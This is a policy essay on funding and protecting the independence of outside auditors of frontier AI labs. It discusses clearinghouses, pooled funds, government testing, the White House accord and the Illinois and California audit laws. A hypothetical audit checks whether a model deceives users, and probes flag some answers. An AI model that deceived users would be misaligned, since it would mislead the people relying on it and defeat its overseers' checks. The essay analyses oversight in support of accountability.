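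The EU's AI Office has gone furthest towards an answer. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Under the proposal, evaluators should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". This test is much stricter than AEF-1's ban on control. An evaluator that got 40% of its income from the developer would probably fail, and one whose access the developer could end at will might fail too. But the criterion refers to the developer under examination, so it would not obviously catch a competitor's or donor's shareholding.

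The Office chose the participants partly for their experience evaluating models, so some were probably commenting on how the Office would score their own organisations. They suggested changes to criteria including financial and management independence. This conflict of interest is less worrying than in the Forum's case, because the Office makes the final decision and does not sell evaluations. The Office published its response in October and described it as its current view, which may change.

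Which evaluators qualify will depend largely on how the Office combines their scores. Suppose it gave up to 10 points for qualifications and 10 for independence, and accepted any evaluator with a total of at least 12. A brilliant team that depended heavily on the lab could pass with 10 and 2, while a competent team with weaker ties would fail with 6 and 5. A separate minimum for independence could exclude the first team. It might also leave very few evaluators to choose from, because the teams that know most about frontier models tend to have worked with the companies that build them.

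## Proposals to separate the auditor's pay from the company audited

An official list of qualified evaluators would still leave each lab to pick one and pay its bill. Critics of accounting have long wanted to take those decisions away from the company being audited. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the American watchdog group POGO, lists options that include having a regulator, stock exchange or insurer assign the auditor, and having the government do the audit itself. The accounting industry has fought even milder reforms, such as limits on how long a firm may keep a client. The AI auditing industry is still too small to resist reform that way. Several groups have proposed ways to fund AI audits without a contract between the auditor and the lab.

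### The main designs

The most ambitious plan is a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect a fee from AI companies that opt in, and assign a firm to each audit. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose it in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit science policy group. The labs would still pay for the audits, but firms would not need a lab's approval to get work.

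Garcia and Siegel Singh want private firms to do the testing, under government supervision, because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. These decisions include *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. But a president who could pressure a testing agency could also pressure the clearinghouse. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. An administration that agreed could keep such groups off the accredited list, however good their work.

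Another weakness is that the fee is optional, so a lab with something to hide could stay out. Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, hopes business customers and insurers will push labs towards outside audits by demanding them, according to The Decoder. The same pressure could persuade labs to join a clearinghouse, but probably only if customers rejected audits by firms the labs had chosen.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the labs jointly pay into a fund for assessments. It draws on the history of German boiler inspection. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association became the first TÜV, and TÜV inspectors now check cars and much else. The example shows that an industry can pay for its own inspectors and end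 up with a respected system. However, as the boilers' insurer, the association presumably lost money when an inspector missed a crack. An AI fund would have no such reason to be strict unless it also had to pay for some of the damage.

A common fund also leaves open who picks the auditor. Whoever runs the fund would need to make that choice, because an auditor the lab chose would still have to please the lab.

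Governments can avoid the problem of fees by testing models themselves at public expense. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers for a month of access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but it did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release the framework.

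A government tester does not need a lab's fees, but it may have other reasons to be lenient. The government may buy the lab's models for its agencies, or want its country's companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals. If the tester keeps its methods and results secret, the public cannot judge whether these interests affected the test.

Philanthropy already pays for much of the outside work on frontier models, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support the assessments they want. It can also reintroduce ties to the labs. AVERI, which campaigns for independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*), raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. The Decoder quotes Brundage as saying that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may well be right, and AVERI's campaign would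 put the donors' own employers under more scrutiny.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who accredits it | Who grants access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The lab | The lab | Usually nobody | The lab |
| Federal clearinghouse | Labs that opt in | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The lab, unless a law or the scheme's rules require it |
| Pooled fund | Labs jointly | The fund, if labs give up the choice | Nobody, unless the fund sets standards | The lab |
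| Government testing | Taxpayers | The government uses its own staff or hires a firm | The government sets its own standards | The lab, unless a law requires it |
| Philanthropy | Donors | The evaluator volunteers and the lab agrees | Usually nobody | The lab |

Separating the auditor's pay from the company hardly changes the company's control over access. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it could assess the company only because Anthropic gave it access. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* predicts that access will become harder to get as labs tighten their security, so more donor funding would not be enough to make auditors independent.

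### One audit under two systems

Suppose a lab plans to release a model in April and claims that the model does not deceive users. An interpretability team will check the claim.

Labs currently decide whether to have an audit. For example, a lab might ask two teams for proposals. One wants three months with the training checkpoints, and the other offers to spend six weeks running deception probes on the finished model for $1 million. The lab picks the shorter audit because it is cheaper and will finish before the launch. These are ordinary business reasons, but as a result nobody will examine whether training rewarded deception. The contract also lets the lab comment on the draft and redact confidential material.

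The team's probe flags 4% of the model's answers to questions about its own instructions. The team thinks about half of these are false alarms, while the lab thinks all of them are. The lab also asks the team to remove the figure, saying it would help people attack the model. The published report replaces "signs of deception" with "activations that merit further study" and omits the figure. The new wording may even be more accurate. But the lab will choose an auditor for its next model in June, and the team cannot rule out that this affected how readily it agreed to the changes.

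Suppose the lab has joined the clearinghouse, paid its annual fee and agreed to an audit before each major release. The clearinghouse randomly picks an accredited team with no stake in the lab, pays the team a fixed fee and sets the questions, including the one about training. The Federation of American Scientists' plan includes the industry fee and the neutral assignment of auditors, but the other details are assumptions.

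The lab may already have influenced this audit by lobbying over the accreditation standards and the list of questions. It can do so again when the team asks for checkpoints, by saying they are too sensitive, offering activations from only a few layers, or taking five weeks to set up the interface. When the draft arrives, the lab can dispute the 4% figure as before, but the clearinghouse decides what must stay secret and who gets the next job. The team can therefore keep its wording without risking its income from that lab. If the published report is harsh, the lab can still leave the scheme.

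Under the clearinghouse, a lab would no longer choose its auditor, set the audit's scope or decide whether to renew the contract, much as the Gujarat reforms stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors. But the law required Gujarat's plants to get audits. To stop a lab from withholding records or leaving, lawmakers would have to make membership compulsory and give the assigned auditors a right to see what they need.

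### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The accord calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

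Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. He said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place for their technical safety controls, so some auditors may start work before there are standards to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a lab could meet its commitment by signing a contract by 31 December for a review that takes two years.

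Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord calls for independent assessment but does not define who may carry it out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Because of this gap, which the article's headline describes as a "giant loophole", two labs could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. In her example, a firm helps design a lab's safety controls, agrees to a narrow review of them and then issues a favourable report.

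Avani Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules would probably bring it business. The article discloses this. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, called for rules in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) and acknowledged the commercial benefit. He argued that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper competitors who cut corners.

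Desai is right about the gap, whatever her motives. OpenAI has presented its embedded pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and one of the four groups in that pilot is Goodfire, with which it had discussed a takeover. The accord's third layer provides no way to determine whether Goodfire counts as independent.

Desai's remedies are more open to question. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts, outside checks on audit quality and, where appropriate, accreditation. All of these would help, but the lab would still choose and pay the auditor. Depending on the criteria, accreditation could also favour established assurance firms over small research groups that know far more about how models work internally. Desai accepts that audits need expertise in both assurance and model internals.

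### State laws and federal drafts

Illinois law already addresses part of Desai's complaint. The governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Earlier AI safety laws in California and New York only require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

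The Illinois conditions, set out in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, bar a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but not on terms that depend on the results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer must also give the auditor access to the materials the auditor reasonably needs.

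On a plain reading of the Illinois rule, Goodfire could not do this audit for Anthropic while Anthropic owned any Goodfire shares. That is close to the SEC's rule for accountants and stricter than AEF-1, which would call for disclosure. The Illinois rule would probably not cover Menlo Ventures, which has invested in both companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, an earlier text of the law, defined affiliates by control, and a minority investor does not normally control a company. Gifts from a lab's employees also seem to fall outside the rule, because the employees are not the developer.

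California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills to regulate AI auditors in September 2026, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 deals with how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, only registered auditors may offer or carry out AI audits. The coalition, an advocacy group, testified for the California bills and suggested wording for the Illinois bill.

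AB 1405 also covers job talks, which AEF-1's checklist leaves out. According to a summary on CalMatters from before the bill became law, auditors may not negotiate for or accept a job with the company while taking part in its audit. They must also turn down an audit if they have any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. If METR's assessment of Anthropic had been an audit under this law, the evaluator who was discussing a job there would have had to end the talks or leave the team.

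Industry associations, including TechCA, opposed an earlier version of the registry, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. In Virginia, which is further behind, the legislature has asked a commission to recommend how the state could license auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

Like the rules for accountants, the Illinois and California laws address the auditor's other ties but let the audited company pay the fee.

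Anthropic's draft federal bill would regulate auditors more lightly than California does. Politico published the draft in October 2026, after the company circulated it confidentially in Congress. Evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. If the new version still overrides state laws broadly, it could remove California's registry and the Illinois ban on financial ties before either has had much effect.

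There are reasonable objections to licensing auditors. A small research group might spend months getting a licence, and officials might license firms that have good paperwork but little ability to inspect a model. A law could forbid financial ties between labs and auditors without requiring licences. If a law neither required licences nor banned those ties, labs could hire almost anyone and call the audit independent. Congress has at least one other text to consider. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle that covers independent verification.

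### Objections and replies

#### Too few people can do the work

A neutral body that assigns auditors can choose well only if it has several good teams to choose from. Suppose four teams in the country can inspect a frontier model's activations, and two have ties to the lab that needs an audit. The body must then choose between the other two, and each will expect to audit the same lab again soon. If one is busy, the body has to appoint the other.

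Even skilled teams may get evaluations wrong. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy non-profit, points out that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

The clearinghouse's supporters can reply that funding would lead more people to learn the necessary skills. Their plan includes stable funding for new auditing firms, and a researcher who can count on several years of assigned work has more reason to start one. Ordinary assurance firms could also check whether a lab follows its own procedures, leaving specialists free to examine the model. The clearinghouse could test applicants by asking them to find faults that another team had planted in a model. These measures would not produce enough interpretability auditors by next year, but the Illinois audits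 do not start until 2028 and do not require examining the model's internals.

#### The labs could capture the pool

*Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, notes the concern that companies can capture the auditors they hire. Paying auditors from a pool funded by several labs reduces this risk but does not remove it. If six labs each contribute $5 million a year, the pool has $30 million, and a lab that leaves after a harsh report cuts it by a sixth. An audit firm earning $3 million a year from the pool would then lose about $500,000 if every firm's pay fell by the same proportion. If the firm earned its $3 million directly from that lab, it would lose all of it.

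But the other firms would also lose money over a report they did not write, and they might start to resent auditors whose reports drive labs away. The danger is greater if fees depend on revenue, because a lab with half the industry's revenue would pay half the pool and could put every auditor's budget at risk by threatening to leave.

Labs could commit to paying for five years at a time and give up any seat on the body that assigns audits. A compulsory levy would be better, since no lab could withdraw from it. Without such protections, the pool could be worse than direct contracts in one respect, because readers would trust a report from a federal clearinghouse more than one from a firm the lab had hired. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

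#### Governments need the labs' permission too

Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in evaluation work, argues that the US government has no permanent, independent capability to assess what new models can do. Even a government with the money and staff for this work could still know only what a lab had decided to show it. Under the US executive order, a lab can refuse the requested month of access. Britain's publicly funded AI Security Institute got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

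A government can change the law, unlike a charity or a pooled fund. The European Commission's draft rules would let the Commission demand a model's weights. NTIA wanted the US government to support independent auditors and build its own capacity to evaluate models as a backstop. Combining the two makes sense because private teams can try more methods than one agency would, and a public tester with legal powers can step in when a lab refuses to cooperate.

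#### Strict bans could leave nobody

The number of auditors a ban would exclude depends on its terms. If the law barred anyone who charges any frontier lab for work from doing an interpretability audit of Anthropic, it would exclude Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Epoch AI. Goodfire would also be excluded, because Anthropic owns shares in it. METR would qualify, but it does little or no interpretability work. That would leave Transluce, which got about a third of its 2025 revenue in gifts from Anthropic's employees. If the law counted such gifts as a tie, none of the six could do the audit.

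The Illinois ban is much narrower. Of the six, it would most clearly exclude Goodfire, and only from auditing Anthropic. The field would lose very little auditing capacity, but many of the ties would remain. A regulator could begin with a ban like this, require disclosure of the remaining ties, and extend the ban once enough teams can do the audits.
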